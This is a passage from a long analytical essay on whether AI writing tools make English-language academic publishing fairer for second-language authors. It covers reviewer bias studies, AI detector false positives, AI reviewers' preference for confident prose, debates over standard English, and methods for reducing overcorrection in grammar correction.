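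As evidence that language affects reviews, Flowerdew cites a study of 95 papers by European scholars in education and psychology. At least one editor or reviewer treated English or language as a significant problem in 58 of them (61%, though Flowerdew gives 68%). The comments do not show that this problem determined whether any paper was accepted. Flowerdew takes no strong position on whether reviewers are biased. He worries mainly that universities might use Hyland's argument as an excuse not to offer language support.

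The equity argument only requires English to be an extra obstacle, not the biggest one. Hyland wrote in 2016 that nobody had the data to compare the difficulties of L2 and native authors. A later survey by Amano and colleagues provides some of that data, which is evidence against his position.

### Do reviewers mark down the research itself?

Reviewers' bias is harder to establish. In *Preliminary evidence of linguistic bias in academic reviewing*, Politzer-Ahles, Girolamo and Ghali (2020) tested for it in an experiment with four real abstracts about speech and language. They had the abstracts translated into Chinese and back, then edited them so that the science stayed the same but the English was noticeably non-standard. For example, "much research has focused on" became "much of the research focused on". Scholars who knew nothing about the writers rated the abstracts' scientific quality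 on a five-point scale.

The non-standard versions received lower ratings (*b* = −1.34, *p* = 0.048). If the statistical model had its usual form, their odds of a higher rating were about 26% of those for standard English. But the estimate is imprecise. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 99%, so the penalty could be very large or close to nothing.

The experiment also had problems. Of the 102 people who started the survey, only 53 rated any abstract. Because of a setup error, only two of the four abstracts ever appeared in non-standard English, and the language clearly affected the ratings of just one of them. Among the 37 people who rated every abstract, the effect of language was not statistically significant. The researchers call the results inconclusive.

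They had also made the English worse than that of most L2 scholars they knew, so a typical L2 author would probably face a smaller penalty than the one they were trying to measure. There is fairly good evidence that working in English takes L2 researchers extra time, but much weaker evidence that human reviewers undervalue sound research because of its grammar.

### Who could get help before

The 2021 survey supports the second premise. Japanese researchers, who come from a rich country with low average English proficiency, tended to pay professional editors. L2 researchers from countries with moderate proficiency, such as Spain and Ukraine, tended to ask someone to check their English as a favour. Those from Bangladesh and Nepal did neither for most of their papers, presumably because they lacked the money.

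A chatbot could therefore make the most difference in countries like Bangladesh and Nepal, where authors often had no help before. But a chatbot may guess at the meaning of an unclear sentence where an editor would ask, and an author with limited English may not notice a wrong guess.

Free help can also be unequal, because AI companies generally keep their strongest models, or heavy use of them, for paying customers. In Karpo and Chernodub's tests, GPT-5.4's corrections matched the annotators' more often than several other models' did, so a student who can only afford a weaker model may have more needless changes to check. Still, this gap is probably much smaller than the old one between having a professional editor and having nobody.

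The tools help native speakers too, so they can save L2 writers a lot of time without making the competition much more equal. Suppose, in line with the survey, that a first draft takes a native speaker 100 hours and an L2 writer 151. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, AI suggestions cut writing time by 30% for Americans and 35% for Indians. If the same savings applied here, the native speaker would need 70 hours and the L2 writer 98. The gap would shrink from 51 hours to 28, but the L2 writer would still need 40% more time. The experiment used short essays about food and festivals, which are a poor guide to papers, and the difference between 30% and 35% could be chance. But judging whether the tools make publishing fairer requires comparing how much time each group saves.

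### Output and readability

The best evidence on this comparison comes from Kusumegi and colleagues' *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (*Science*, 2025). The study used data from arXiv and two similar websites, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social sciences). It followed researchers before and after they began using AI, and compared them with similar researchers who did not use it.

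Adopters went on to post an estimated 23.7% to 89.3% more papers, depending on the field and the authors' background. According to *LLMs’ impact on science*, a news article on the study, authors with Asian names at Asian institutions nearly doubled their output on bioRxiv and SSRN and raised it by over 40% on arXiv. One would expect this if English had been holding them back.

However, a name and an address are a rough guide to someone's English, since many researchers in India and Singapore have used English all their lives. Researchers may also start using AI when they already have more to write up, such as at the end of a large project, and comparing them with similar researchers may not fully remove this effect. Most importantly, these websites do not peer-review papers, so the study shows that L2 authors can submit more papers to editors, but not that editors accept a larger share of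 them.

AI tools may also benefit other groups unequally, narrowing some gaps while widening others. Filimonovic and colleagues cite research on SSRN in which men's output grew more than women's with AI, widening an existing gap. They also cite their own earlier work in the social sciences, where early-career researchers benefited most.

L2 researchers' writing has also become more readable, especially in countries whose languages are distant from English, according to Prakash and colleagues (2025), as reported by Filimonovic and colleagues. Papers by teams from such countries converged somewhat more toward US papers.

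But readability is a doubtful measure of whether an author's English meets journals' expectations. Readability formulas typically count the lengths of words and sentences, which can stay much the same even when an editor corrects a great deal. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) examined 6,000 documents by second-language writers before and after professional editing. The editors typically made about 200 changes per document, but the average reading level, in years of American schooling, fell only from 14.51 to 14.42. Readability could therefore have risen after ChatGPT because authors are using shorter sentences, even if reviewers find their English no more acceptable.

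Fairness also matters for readers. In the 2021 survey, researchers from countries with low English proficiency had a larger time gap in reading than in writing. If chatbots make prose denser, as several studies of their style suggest, a Nepali student may save time writing her own paper but lose some of it reading other people's.

### When polish is cheap

Before chatbots, reviewers could take sophisticated prose as a sign of a careful author. Kusumegi and colleagues found that among papers written without AI, those with more complex writing were more likely to reach a peer-reviewed journal or conference. Among AI-assisted papers, those with more complex writing were less likely to be published. Promotional language followed the same pattern.

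Some researchers conclude that complex AI-generated language often disguises weak research. If editors stopped trusting polished writing, they would have to judge the research itself, which would help L2 authors whose research is strong. But editors short of time might instead rely on another shortcut, such as the reputation of the author's university, which would hurt researchers at little-known institutions.

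Reviewers' reactions to chatbot prose could also explain the reversal. If reviewers recognise and dislike such prose, they will reject heavily polished papers more often, even when the research is good. This would hurt L2 authors who asked for elaborate English. Because Kusumegi and colleagues used publication as their measure of merit, they would have counted those rejections as evidence of weaker science. Researchers could separate the two explanations by showing reviewers the same paper with plain and with elaborate AI editing.

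### False accusations

AI detectors, programs that estimate whether a machine wrote a text, can penalise L2 authors who never used AI. Liang and colleagues made the problem widely known in 2023. They ran seven detectors on 91 essays by L2 writers for the TOEFL, an English proficiency test. On average, the detectors labelled more than half of these essays AI-generated, but they labelled nearly all of a set of essays by American eighth-graders human-written. However, the two sets of essays also differed in topic, purpose and the age of their writers, and the detectors are now old.

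Park and colleagues avoided that problem by comparing two versions of each document, the L2 author's original and a native-speaking editor's revision. They obtained 135,389 documents from Wordvice, an editing company. More than a third were for university admissions rather than research. The table shows how often six of the 13 detectors they tested wrongly flagged documents from before ChatGPT.

| Detector | Originals flagged | Edited versions flagged |
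|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| BiScope | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

A journal that ran 1,000 such documents through Fast-DetectGPT would wrongly suspect about 250 authors, compared with six if it used BiScope. Professional editing cut MAGE's false alarms by about half but raised Fast-DetectGPT's by a quarter. Elsewhere the paper gives somewhat different sizes for these changes, but the same directions. Authors usually don't know which detector a journal uses, so they can't tell whether improving their English will lower or raise their risk of being wrongly suspected.

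These results do not show that detectors are biased against L2 writers in particular, because the study included no writing by native speakers. A detector that flags everything flags both groups equally, and its 100% rate probably reflects the cut-off that the researchers applied. They tested publicly available detectors, not the commercial ones that many universities buy. One of the three researchers works for Wordvice. The study does show that results depend heavily on the choice of detector, and that a false alarm can depend on how someone edited a text rather than on who wrote it.

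Many journals ask authors who use AI to declare it, and a reviewer may think less of their paper as a result. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that AI use is about twice as common in biomedical papers from countries where most people are not native English speakers. If every author declared it and each declaration did the same damage, papers from those countries would be marked down about twice as often. Authors who didn't declare it would avoid the penalty, so the rule would also put honest authors at a disadvantage. Hiring a human editor seldom raises the same suspicion, which again favours authors with money.

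### AI reviewers

Reviewers increasingly use AI as well. *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI reviewers favour native-sounding English. It used 504 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, half accepted and half rejected. Claude Opus 5 rewrote each paper in four ways: with features typical of native writing, with features typical of second-language writing, in a confident tone, and in a hesitant tone. Six other models then reviewed every version.

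| AI reviewer | Native version scored higher / L2 version scored higher | Confident version higher / hesitant version higher |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 17% / 14% | 20% / 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19% / 21% | 40% / 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 33% / 32% | 36% / 27% |
| Gemma 3 | 24% / 19% | 52% / 9% |
| Qwen3 VL | 19% / 17% | 36% / 10% |
| GLM 4.7 | 37% / 34% | 55% / 19% |

None of the differences between native and second-language style was statistically significant, but all six models clearly favored confident writing over hesitant writing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted 21% of the papers only in their confident version and 2.8% only in their hesitant version.

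The L2 versions contained no grammatical mistakes, but they differed from the native ones in features such as a narrower vocabulary and less varied sentences. They therefore resemble a paper whose errors have already been corrected. Making such a paper sound native as well would have gained its author almost nothing with these reviewers. The study doesn't show how the same models treat papers that still contain errors.

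The absence of bias is not guaranteed either. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues told three of the models to give substantial weight to linguistic style and presentation, GPT-5.5 preferred the native version 6.8 times as often as the L2 version, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 the ratio was 4.3. The instruction did not mention native speakers. A conference could therefore create a bias against L2 authors by adding a sentence about presentation to its guidelines.

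The reviewers' preference for confidence comes partly from marking down extreme caution. The hesitant versions had 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words, about nine times as many as the originals, and every reviewer scored them lower than the originals. Only two reviewers scored the confident versions significantly higher than the originals.

It isn't obvious which authors this hurts. Hyland cites a small comparison in which British medical researchers hedged more than Sudanese ones, so native speakers in that field might lose more. Chatbots could also change who is hurt, since GPT-4 hedged much less than British students in Jiang and Hyland's comparison. An author who lets a chatbot remove hedges may get a better review from an AI reviewer, but the paper's claims will then sound more certain than the author intended.

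### What better English leaves in place

Some of the disadvantage is unrelated to prose, so a writing tool cannot remove it. Hyland describes studies in which journals and conferences favoured authors from the United States and Canada. In one, hiding authors' identities from reviewers reduced the preference by 34%. This did not change the English, so that part of the preference must have come from who the authors were or where they worked.

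Money and isolation also matter. A Chinese scholar told Hyland about working at a provincial university with no grants, a small library and no professor to ask for help. A chatbot might partly replace the professor by explaining what journal editors expect, but it can't fund experiments. A Hong Kong researcher complained that nobody abroad cares about Hong Kong schools unless the author frames the study to interest foreign readers, which takes more than correct grammar.

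China's recent success shows that researchers can overcome the barrier to publication on a huge scale without getting equal attention abroad. *The Geography of Science* reports that China now produces over 35% of papers in top journals. Yet citations to Chinese research, even the best of it, come disproportionately from within China, and 40% of breakthrough publications concern US topics.

Scientists also have to speak. In the 2021 survey, because of the language barrier, about half of early-career researchers from Japan and Spain often or always avoided giving talks in English, and about 30% often or always avoided English-language conferences. A chatbot can help someone write and rehearse a talk, but the speaker still has to answer questions afterwards. An author whose papers now read fluently may even face higher expectations in person.

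### Easier entry or equal treatment?

The evidence suggests that AI tools make it easier to enter academic publishing. Having to write in English puts L2 researchers at a disadvantage, those from poorer countries had the least help with the language, and authors in Asia have posted many more papers since they began using AI. Even if nothing else changes, scientists benefit from spending less time correcting their English because they have more time for research.

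The evidence does not establish equal treatment, which is a stronger claim. Equal treatment would require editors and reviewers to judge equally good papers alike, whoever wrote them and whatever help the writers had. Cheap editing may remove one reason for unequal judgements, but detectors and suspicion of AI can introduce others. The experiment with AI reviewers is the most encouraging result, though it concerns error-free papers in one field.

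Repeating the 2021 survey would be a good first test. If AI has removed the language barrier, the share of L2 researchers who often have to improve their English during revision should have fallen from 43% to near the native speakers' 3.4%. Journals could also compare acceptance rates by country before and after 2022, using papers that reviewers had rated equally for their methods. If requests to fix the English have become rare but the gap in acceptance rates hasn't changed, Hyland would be largely right that the main obstacles are not language.

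## Does a common standard marginalise other ways of writing?

AI tools make it easier for L2 researchers to submit papers to English-language journals. Many sociolinguists accept this but object that authors give up their own ways of writing in return. They also think this harms other writers, because each author who switches to the standard makes the remaining local usage look more like a mistake.

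### No good default

Smith and colleagues use the term "standard AI-generated language ideology" for the process by which chatbots treat Standard American English as normal and so reinforce the belief that it is the most appropriate English. A chatbot can do this without commenting on anyone's grammar. Someone in Lagos who gets every answer in American English may come to see it as the way educated people write. People also tend to trust automated systems too much, which could strengthen the effect.

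Smith and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how this default affects speakers of other varieties. Their closest evidence comes from American schools, where pressure to adopt the standard has affected Black pupils' achievement and self-image. But those pupils are children whose teachers grade them, so the findings may not apply to a researcher who asks a chatbot to check an abstract.

Changing the default would create other problems. A chatbot that answers in the user's variety of English may produce a caricature of it. A convincing imitation would help outsiders pose as members of a community. Russian misinformation bots, for example, have posed as Black Americans. If developers block such output altogether, speakers can't use the tool fully in their own variety. Smith and colleagues conclude that popular models have "no clear way" to avoid all of these problems.

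Maria Kuteeva, a linguist at Stockholm University, asked ChatGPT to rewrite one of her abstracts in Nigerian English and got a caricature. The result, which she quotes in a discussion published by Ugwuanyi and colleagues, includes "these LLMs get their own wahala" ("wahala" means trouble). Kingsley Ugwuanyi, who led the discussion, points out that this is Nigerian Pidgin, a different language. A Nigerian academic's abstract would normally look much like a British one, with perhaps a few local usages. ChatGPT could write standard English or Pidgin, but it missed the variety that Nigerian academics publish in. Kuteeva made a single attempt with a short instruction, though Christian Mair and Esther Airemionkhale got similar results.

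### Standard English and standard knowledge

Kuteeva and Andersson (2024), in *Diversity and standards in writing for publication in the age of AI*, argue that chatbots favour dominant ways of doing research as well as dominant English, and lack information about local contexts. They expect both writing and knowledge to become more uniform as a result. They accept that chatbots can also explain how publishing works and give people access to research from richer countries.

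Kuteeva asked ChatGPT what reviewers for applied linguistics journals most often criticise, and it advised authors to cite more recent studies and make their language clearer. She regards these as Anglophone conventions rather than universal ones. The advice probably describes what such reviewers ask for, so it would help a new author. But citing recent studies is hard at a university that can't afford journal subscriptions, and a chatbot that repeats the advice to everyone may make it seem like a universal rule of good research.

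Sender Dovchin, an applied linguist at Curtin University in Australia, calls the problem "algorithmic colonialingualism". She means that AI systems are based on standard varieties of English and leave out most others, such as the Aboriginal English of First Nations people in Australia. She argues that they also badly handle translanguaging, the way many multilingual people move freely between languages in conversation. She proposes that developers design the systems together with Indigenous people, migrants and people from the Global South (roughly, the poorer and formerly colonised countries).

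The word "colonial" points to who makes the decisions. Kuteeva notes that large companies in the United States and China choose the training text and the filters. Lau (2024) adds in *Is ChatGPT taking over the language classroom* that developers treat text as data and ignore its connection to the people who wrote it. Collecting more Nigerian text would therefore not be enough, because the model would still have no record of which usages educated Nigerians consider correct.

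### Disagreements among the critics

The five scholars who answered Ugwuanyi's questions agree that AI favours dominant varieties, but they disagree about how much this matters and what to do about it. Mair suspects that language is "merely the tip of an iceberg". He thinks scholars in many countries suffer more from a lack of recent literature and from research agendas set by richer countries. If he is right, a chatbot that wrote perfect Nigerian English would do little for Nigerian researchers.

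They also disagree about the effect on manuscripts. Mair says quality has improved because authors now have their drafts proofread. Kuteeva sees fewer papers that need language correction, but more submissions and no improvement in the research. Dovchin hasn't noticed much change. Iker Erdocia finds many AI-assisted texts formulaic, though he admits they "often get the job done". He calls himself agnostic about whether AI makes publishing more democratic.

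They disagree even about the Pidgin mistake. Kuteeva treats it as evidence of stereotyping, while Airemionkhale, who is Nigerian, calls the presence of Pidgin in AI "a step towards visibility". On remedies, Dovchin wants journals and universities to adopt policies that discourage automatic standardisation. Mair expects detailed rules to be out of date by the time anyone approves them, and would prefer agreement on a few core values. Kuteeva gives individual scholars much of the responsibility for making sure a model does not erase their voice.

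All five work in the Global North: in Germany, Ireland, Australia, Sweden and the United States. Ugwuanyi, who is also Nigerian, works in London. He acknowledges this as a limitation, and it is a serious one, because a lecturer in Nigeria with no money for editing might resent the American default more than these scholars do, or might care far more about getting published. Ugwuanyi also invited only people whose work involves World Englishes, so their agreement doesn't show what researchers in general think.

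### The case for a common standard

The main defence of a common standard is that it lets strangers read one another's work. A chemist in Brazil should not have to learn Indian, Nigerian and Singaporean English to follow the literature. Smith and colleagues reply that American teachers have made the same argument, saying that a common language unites pupils, but that the policy still harmed Black children. This shows that a common standard can do harm, but not that the harm outweighs the benefits when researchers write for readers in other countries.

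A better answer is that the need for international understanding justifies only some corrections. It is a reason to change a phrase that readers might misunderstand, but readers understand "many researches". "Prepone" might puzzle a reader in Seoul, but so might "ballpark figure", which few American editors would consider an error. If the aim were international understanding, editors would have to change some native usage as well.

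Another defence is that people have a right to the language of power. The American educator Lisa Delpit argued in the 1980s that schools should explicitly teach the standard to Black and poor children, because they will need it whether or not the rules are fair. A Nigerian doctoral student may likewise need a publication to get a job, unlike a linguist who celebrates Nigerian English from a secure post. Denying the student a tool that produces standard English would put her at a disadvantage for the sake of a principle she may not share.

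Suresh Canagarajah, an applied linguist from Sri Lanka, offers a way to accept this argument without giving up other varieties. He recommends code-meshing, or deliberately mixing a local variety or another language into academic prose. His best-known example is the linguist Geneva Smitherman, who uses African American English in articles otherwise written in standard academic English. Authors who mesh codes still need to know the standard, so this approach supports teaching it. In Ugwuanyi and colleagues' summary of his more recent work, multilingual scholars negotiate publishers' norms while asserting their own rhetorical identities.

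Suppose an Indian economist writes a paper in standard English but reports that a scheme reached "5 lakh households", explaining once that a lakh is 100,000. Foreign readers can understand the figure, and Indian readers get the unit they use every day. A chatbot asked to polish the paper may well change the phrase to "500,000 households", but the author can change it back.

Code-meshing is easier for some authors than for others. Smitherman was an established scholar writing about language, so readers had reason to assume her choices were deliberate. If an unknown materials scientist makes the same choices, a reviewer may take them for mistakes. Code-meshing shows that the standard and other varieties can be combined in one text, but many authors could not safely try it unless reviewers also changed how they judge such writing.

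### Can writers simply refuse?

Writers don't have to accept a tool's suggestions. Airemionkhale, who often uses Grammarly, says there is sometimes a "tug-of-war" over a word or phrase, but she can always ignore its suggestions. Erdocia also stresses that researchers can edit or completely rewrite what a chatbot produces.

Experienced L2 writers use this freedom in different ways. *Advanced Multilingual Writers' Self-Directed Use of Generative AI in Academic Writing* followed three doctoral and postdoctoral writers. Some of their uses were prescriptive, and others were more like a conversation in which the writer used the AI to work out what they meant. A study of three advanced writers cannot show how most people use AI, and a beginner may not know which suggestions are safe to reject.

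Markl (2025), in *Defining language and managing its use*, argues that individuals have a limited ability to refuse language technology, even when they know exactly what they want. She treats the technology as language management, an effort to change how people use language. Grammarly, for example, lets companies set a "tone profile" for their staff, so an employee may be unable to refuse it. Its advertising also spreads ideas about good writing to people who never use the product. The study concerns workplaces more than universities, but a department or journal could adopt a tool in the same way.

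Critics of the marginalisation argument can also point out that journals demanded American or British English long before chatbots existed. Erdocia agrees, and says the publishing system had already failed to deal with linguistic diversity. An L2 author who stopped using AI would still face the same language demands from reviewers.

However, cheap tools could make that old demand harder to resist, because journals would have less reason to relax a standard that nearly everyone could afford to meet. Times Higher Education's *AI writing tools will not fix academia's language discrimination problem* puts professional editing of an 8,000-word article at about $1,000 and AI tools at $25 a month. Its author, an L2 researcher, argues that the tools still leave the burden of meeting the standard on individual researchers.

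Journals' rules on AI may reinforce this. Moorhouse, Consoli and Curle interviewed ten editors of applied linguistics journals for *Generative AI and the future of writing for publication* (2025). According to Ugwuanyi and colleagues, the editors mostly limited acceptable AI use to polishing language. Polishing is the use most likely to replace an author's own phrasing with standard English.

### When everyone conforms

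Conforming to a common standard can be sensible for each author and still leave authors as a group worse off. Reviewers find a conforming paper easier to accept. But if most authors conform, reviewers see less writing of other kinds and may become less tolerant of it. Future models may then train on the more uniform papers.

Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, turn this idea into a mathematical model. They describe a writer's style by how often the writer uses each of several features. A writer who repeatedly uses the same AI model eventually settles on the style

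*a* = (1 − λ)*r* + λ*q*

Here *r* is the style the writer prefers, *q* is the AI model's style, and λ is how strongly the writer conforms, from 0 to 1. Suppose two writers prefer "kindly" to "please" in 60% and 20% of their requests, and the AI model uses "kindly" in 10%. If both have λ = 0.5, they end up using "kindly" in 35% and 15% of their requests, which halves the gap between them from 40 percentage points to 20.

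In this model, if everyone conforms equally, retraining on such text moves the shared norm but doesn't shrink the gap between writers any further. If the AI learns equally from these two writers, its use of "kindly" ends up at 40%, the average of what they prefer, regardless of the original 10%. The writers settle at 50% and 30%.

The result is less reassuring when some people conform more than others. With retraining, the norm settles at

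*q*\* = Σ*w*ᵢ(1 − λᵢ)*r*ᵢ / Σ*w*ᵢ(1 − λᵢ)

where *w*ᵢ is writer *i*'s share of the new training text. People who conform less have more influence on the norm. Suppose American writers prefer "kindly" in 10% of requests and have λ = 0.2, Indian writers prefer it in 60% and have λ = 0.8, and each group supplies half the text. The norm settles at 20%. The Indians fall from 60% to 28%, while the Americans rise only from 10% to 12%. This is an invented case, but L2 authors do seem to use AI more than native speakers.

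The model probably makes the old norm fade too easily, because it assumes that each round of training keeps only a fixed fraction of the AI model's previous style. Developers may instead keep training on the same old American text and then adjust the AI model to annotators' preferences, so an American default could last much longer.

Thejaswi and colleagues also ask how much authors would choose to conform. In their model, authors gain from being close to the norm (*b*), lose by departing from their preferred style (*c*), and gain from being different from other authors (θ). When one author conforms, the others have less to stand out against, including those who refuse to conform. Authors ignore this cost to others. If they all have the same values of *b*, *c* and θ, they choose

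λ = (*b* − θ) / (*b* − θ + *c*)

or zero if *b* is no larger than θ. The level that is best for the whole group has 2θ in place of θ. The table gives some examples with *c* = 1. Its last column shows the "price of monoculture", which is the diversity at the best level divided by the diversity that authors actually end up with.

| *b* | θ | λ that authors choose | λ that is best for the group | Price of monoculture |
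|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In this model, even strong conformity does no harm if nobody values being different (θ = 0). The conclusion that authors conform too much therefore assumes that they benefit from differing from one another, and the study doesn't measure whether they do. It tests the model only on simulated authors.

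The main calculation also omits readers, whom the paper discusses only in an appendix. If standard English saves readers time, an author who conforms helps them but gets nothing from them in return, so authors could conform too little rather than too much.

Finally, the main result assumes that no two authors depart from the norm in related ways, which fits personal quirks better than World Englishes. Indian authors don't need to sound different from one another, and they benefit when others use the same Indian forms, because editors are then more likely to recognise those forms as established. The loss from conformity might be larger in a model of that benefit, but it would be a different loss from the one in this paper.

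### Do writers lose their voice?

The harm that critics describe most often is that authors can no longer write in a way that feels like their own. *The Published Voice* (2026), a post on the academic publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen, asks whether academic authors had a personal style to begin with, since journals' guidelines and conventions already standardise so much. Erdocia's experience suggests that some do have one. He says he deliberately chose some of the wording that reviewers object to in his papers, as the best way to make his point.

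Editing experiments provide good evidence that AI removes traces of the writer, but they don't show whether writers mind. Erdocia cites Agarwal and colleagues' experiment as showing that ChatGPT tends to convert Indian English into American English. This overstates the result, because the Indian writers' AI-aided texts were still closer to unaided Indian writing than to unaided American writing.

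Evidence from multilingual writers is mixed. *Resisting Homogenization in EAL Writing Education* (Sun, 2026) used screen recordings, drafts and interviews to study how Chinese students wrote with AI. The tools made their writing more fluent and efficient, and the study examined how students weighed this against preserving linguistic and cultural diversity. Airemionkhale uses generative AI cautiously because she fears it could silence her voice. By contrast, an L2 writer wrote *From Language Barrier to AI Bias* (The Scholarly Kitchen, 2025) with help from a version of ChatGPT customised to the writer's own style. The writer says such tools let L2 writers concentrate on ideas, but warns that they may favour Western-style English.

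These accounts show that some writers worry about losing their voice and that others find the tools freeing, sometimes while sharing the worry, but they don't show how common either experience is. A survey could show L2 authors sentences from their published papers beside their original wording and ask which version they would publish if reviewers would accept both. Authors who chose the edited sentence would probably not feel that they had lost much, while those who chose the original would have conformed only because they expected a penalty.

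### Do they lose credibility?

Ugwuanyi and colleagues also describe the problem as epistemic injustice, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for wronging someone as a source of knowledge. For example, a reviewer commits it by trusting a valid result less because the author's English sounds foreign.

There is limited evidence that a common standard marginalises other ways of writing. The experiment in which scholars rated abstracts in standard and non-standard English was inconclusive, and in another study, AI reviewers showed no clear preference for native style over error-free L2 style. Neither study tested whether the spread of AI tools makes reviewers harsher.

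A common standard could marginalise other ways of writing by changing what non-standard English suggests about an author. In 2019, a reviewer who noticed a missing "the" might have concluded only that the author was writing in a second language. Now that AI tools make correction easy, the reviewer might conclude that the author didn't bother to check the paper. But authors who use AI may look dishonest, and those who avoid it may still be suspected of using it. Airemionkhale ran a paper she had written without AI through an AI detector and got what she calls an "unbelievably high" score.

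An experiment could separate the existing prejudice against L2 writing from any new prejudice created by AI tools. Researchers would give reviewers the same paper with a few harmless L2 features, and tell half the reviewers that the author had free access to AI editing. If that half rated the research lower, the availability of the tools would itself be reducing L2 authors' credibility.

### Do fields lose ideas?

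Losing ideas would harm readers as well as authors. In *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) argue that creativity and collective intelligence depend on people thinking differently, and that language models risk standardising language and reasoning. Kuteeva and Andersson make a similar prediction about research.

The monoculture model does not support this prediction, because Thejaswi and colleagues deliberately limit it to wording and style. There is little evidence that AI tools change how L2 authors arrange arguments, and plain grammar correction changed the content of students' essays very little on average. A field could stop using expressions such as "prepone" and "many researches" without losing any hypotheses.

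The danger is greater when researchers ask a chatbot what to study or argue. Models' answers to debate questions were much more alike than people's answers to the same questions, so researchers who take their ideas from models could end up with similar ideas. Dovchin says some of her junior colleagues describe AI tools as "co-researchers", and she suspects academics use them more for brainstorming and structuring than for writing.

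To test for lost ideas, researchers would need to compare the questions authors study before and after they start using AI this way. They would also have to account for older pressures, such as the need to frame local research for foreign readers, which Hyland described years before ChatGPT.

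## Can a tool correct errors and leave the writer's English alone?

Critics would have much less to object to if a tool corrected a Nigerian author's typing errors and left "many researches" alone. Such a tool has to avoid needless changes and recognise which unfamiliar usages are correct. Computer scientists have made good progress on avoiding needless changes, but much less on recognising other varieties of English.

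### Making fewer needless changes

Staruch and colleagues reduced overcorrection by training Google's Gemma 2 model in stages. They first trained it on faulty sentences paired with annotators' corrections. In the last stage, they used only sentences that needed no correction, each paired with an identical copy, to teach it when to change nothing.

In this last stage, the researchers tried raising the learning rate, which controls how strongly each example alters the model. A fivefold increase raised precision (the share of the model's edits that annotators had also made) from 66% to 80%, but lowered recall (the share of the annotators' edits that the model made) from 58% to 25%, so they chose a setting in between.

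*Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (Goto, Sakai and Watanabe, 2026) presents a method that needs no training. It runs one model eight times on the same sentence, with some randomness, and applies only the edits that enough runs make. In one example, Llama 3.1 changed a learner's "travelling" to the American "traveling". The method kept this change when four of the eight runs had to agree, but rejected it when seven had to.

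Karpo and Chernodub changed the instructions instead. They told models to make minimal edits, gave eight examples, and listed 25 categories of error that the models could correct, such as punctuation and determiners ("a", "the"). They also sent sentences in batches, often of 15, because models then made fewer changes per sentence. An AI agent refined the instructions further for each family of models.

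The table shows scores before and after, on the same 4,477 test sentences. F0.5 combines precision and recall, giving precision more weight.

| Method | Model | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training in stages | Gemma 2 (9B) | 58 → 80 | 64 → 69 | 59.5 → 77.4 |
| Voting over eight runs | Gemma 2 (9B) | 58 → 65 | 64 → 60 | 59.5 → 64.0 |
| Voting over eight runs | Qwen3-8B | 55 → 74 | 63 → 54 | 56.3 → 68.7 |
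| Detailed instructions, 15 sentences at once | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53 → 82 | 74 → 66 | 56.5 → 78.3 |

(The "before" scores for training in stages come from Goto and colleagues' test of the same model. Some of the Gemini figures are calculated from others in Karpo and Chernodub's paper.)

These are large improvements. The share of Gemini's edits that annotators had not made fell from 47% to 18%. Training in stages is the only method in the table that also raised recall, but it requires access to the model and suitable data, whereas anyone who can use a chatbot can try the instructions.

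The list of permitted corrections seems to have contributed little, since it helped only two of the seven models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Gemini, the AI agent eventually replaced the list with a plain-language description of what to fix and what to leave alone. The request for minimal edits, the examples and the larger batches of sentences probably helped more.

Larger batches can also make a model miss too many errors. In a development set where Staruch and colleagues counted errors in 67% of the sentences, Qwen3-8B left 81% of the sentences unchanged when it was given 120 at a time. It therefore left errors in at least 48% of the sentences.

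Researchers' drafts may be harder than learners' essays to correct without overcorrecting, because they probably contain fewer errors. Goto and colleagues also used CWEB-G, a test set where errors are rarer. Voting raised Llama 3.1's F0.5 there from 22.9 to 36.9, but even the best of the three general models matched the annotators on only 42% of its edits.

### An error by whose standard?

All these scores compare a tool's edits with annotators' corrections, so they measure how closely the tool follows the annotators' English. In the "travelling" example, the annotators had left the British spelling alone, so a tool scored better for keeping it. A tool would score better for keeping "prepone" only if the annotators accepted the word.

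The annotators also changed "get away from the sunshine" to "get over the sunshine" in that sentence, presumably guessing at what the learner meant. "Get away from" was already grammatical, but a tool that kept it would lose credit for missing a correction.

Voting has a further weakness, because the runs may all agree on replacing a local usage. If each run independently makes a certain change with probability *p*, the chance that at least seven of eight runs make it is

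8*p*⁷(1 − *p*) + *p*⁸

A change that the model makes half the time survives the vote only 3.5% of the time, while one that it makes 95% of the time survives 94% of the time. Voting therefore removes changes that vary from run to run, but if a model nearly always replaces "prepone", that change will almost certainly survive.

A list of permitted corrections doesn't solve this problem either, because it specifies which kinds of error to correct but not whose English to judge them by. If the list includes errors of noun number, as such lists usually do, the model may still change "many researches" to "much research".

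Minimal editing preserves much of the writer's own English. The corrector from Staruch and colleagues left writers' first languages almost as easy to identify as human correction did. But the test used learners' essays and did not measure whether established features of Indian or Nigerian English survived.

The last stage of Staruch and colleagues' training could probably be adapted to protect Indian usage. Including edited academic prose by Indian authors among the sentences that need no correction would train the model to leave that usage alone. Nobody seems to have tested this. A fair test would also need answer keys from annotators who know Indian English. Otherwise, the model might lose points for correctly leaving Indian usage unchanged.

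### Asking a tool to keep regional expressions

Navneet and colleagues measured whether local usage survived. They asked five small open models to improve clarity and grammar "while preserving cultural voice & regional expressions". The models erased 29% less Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian usage than when asked to make the same texts more professional. But most of this gain came from dropping the word "professional". Compared with a plain request for better clarity and grammar, the request to preserve regional expressions reduced erasure by only 12%.

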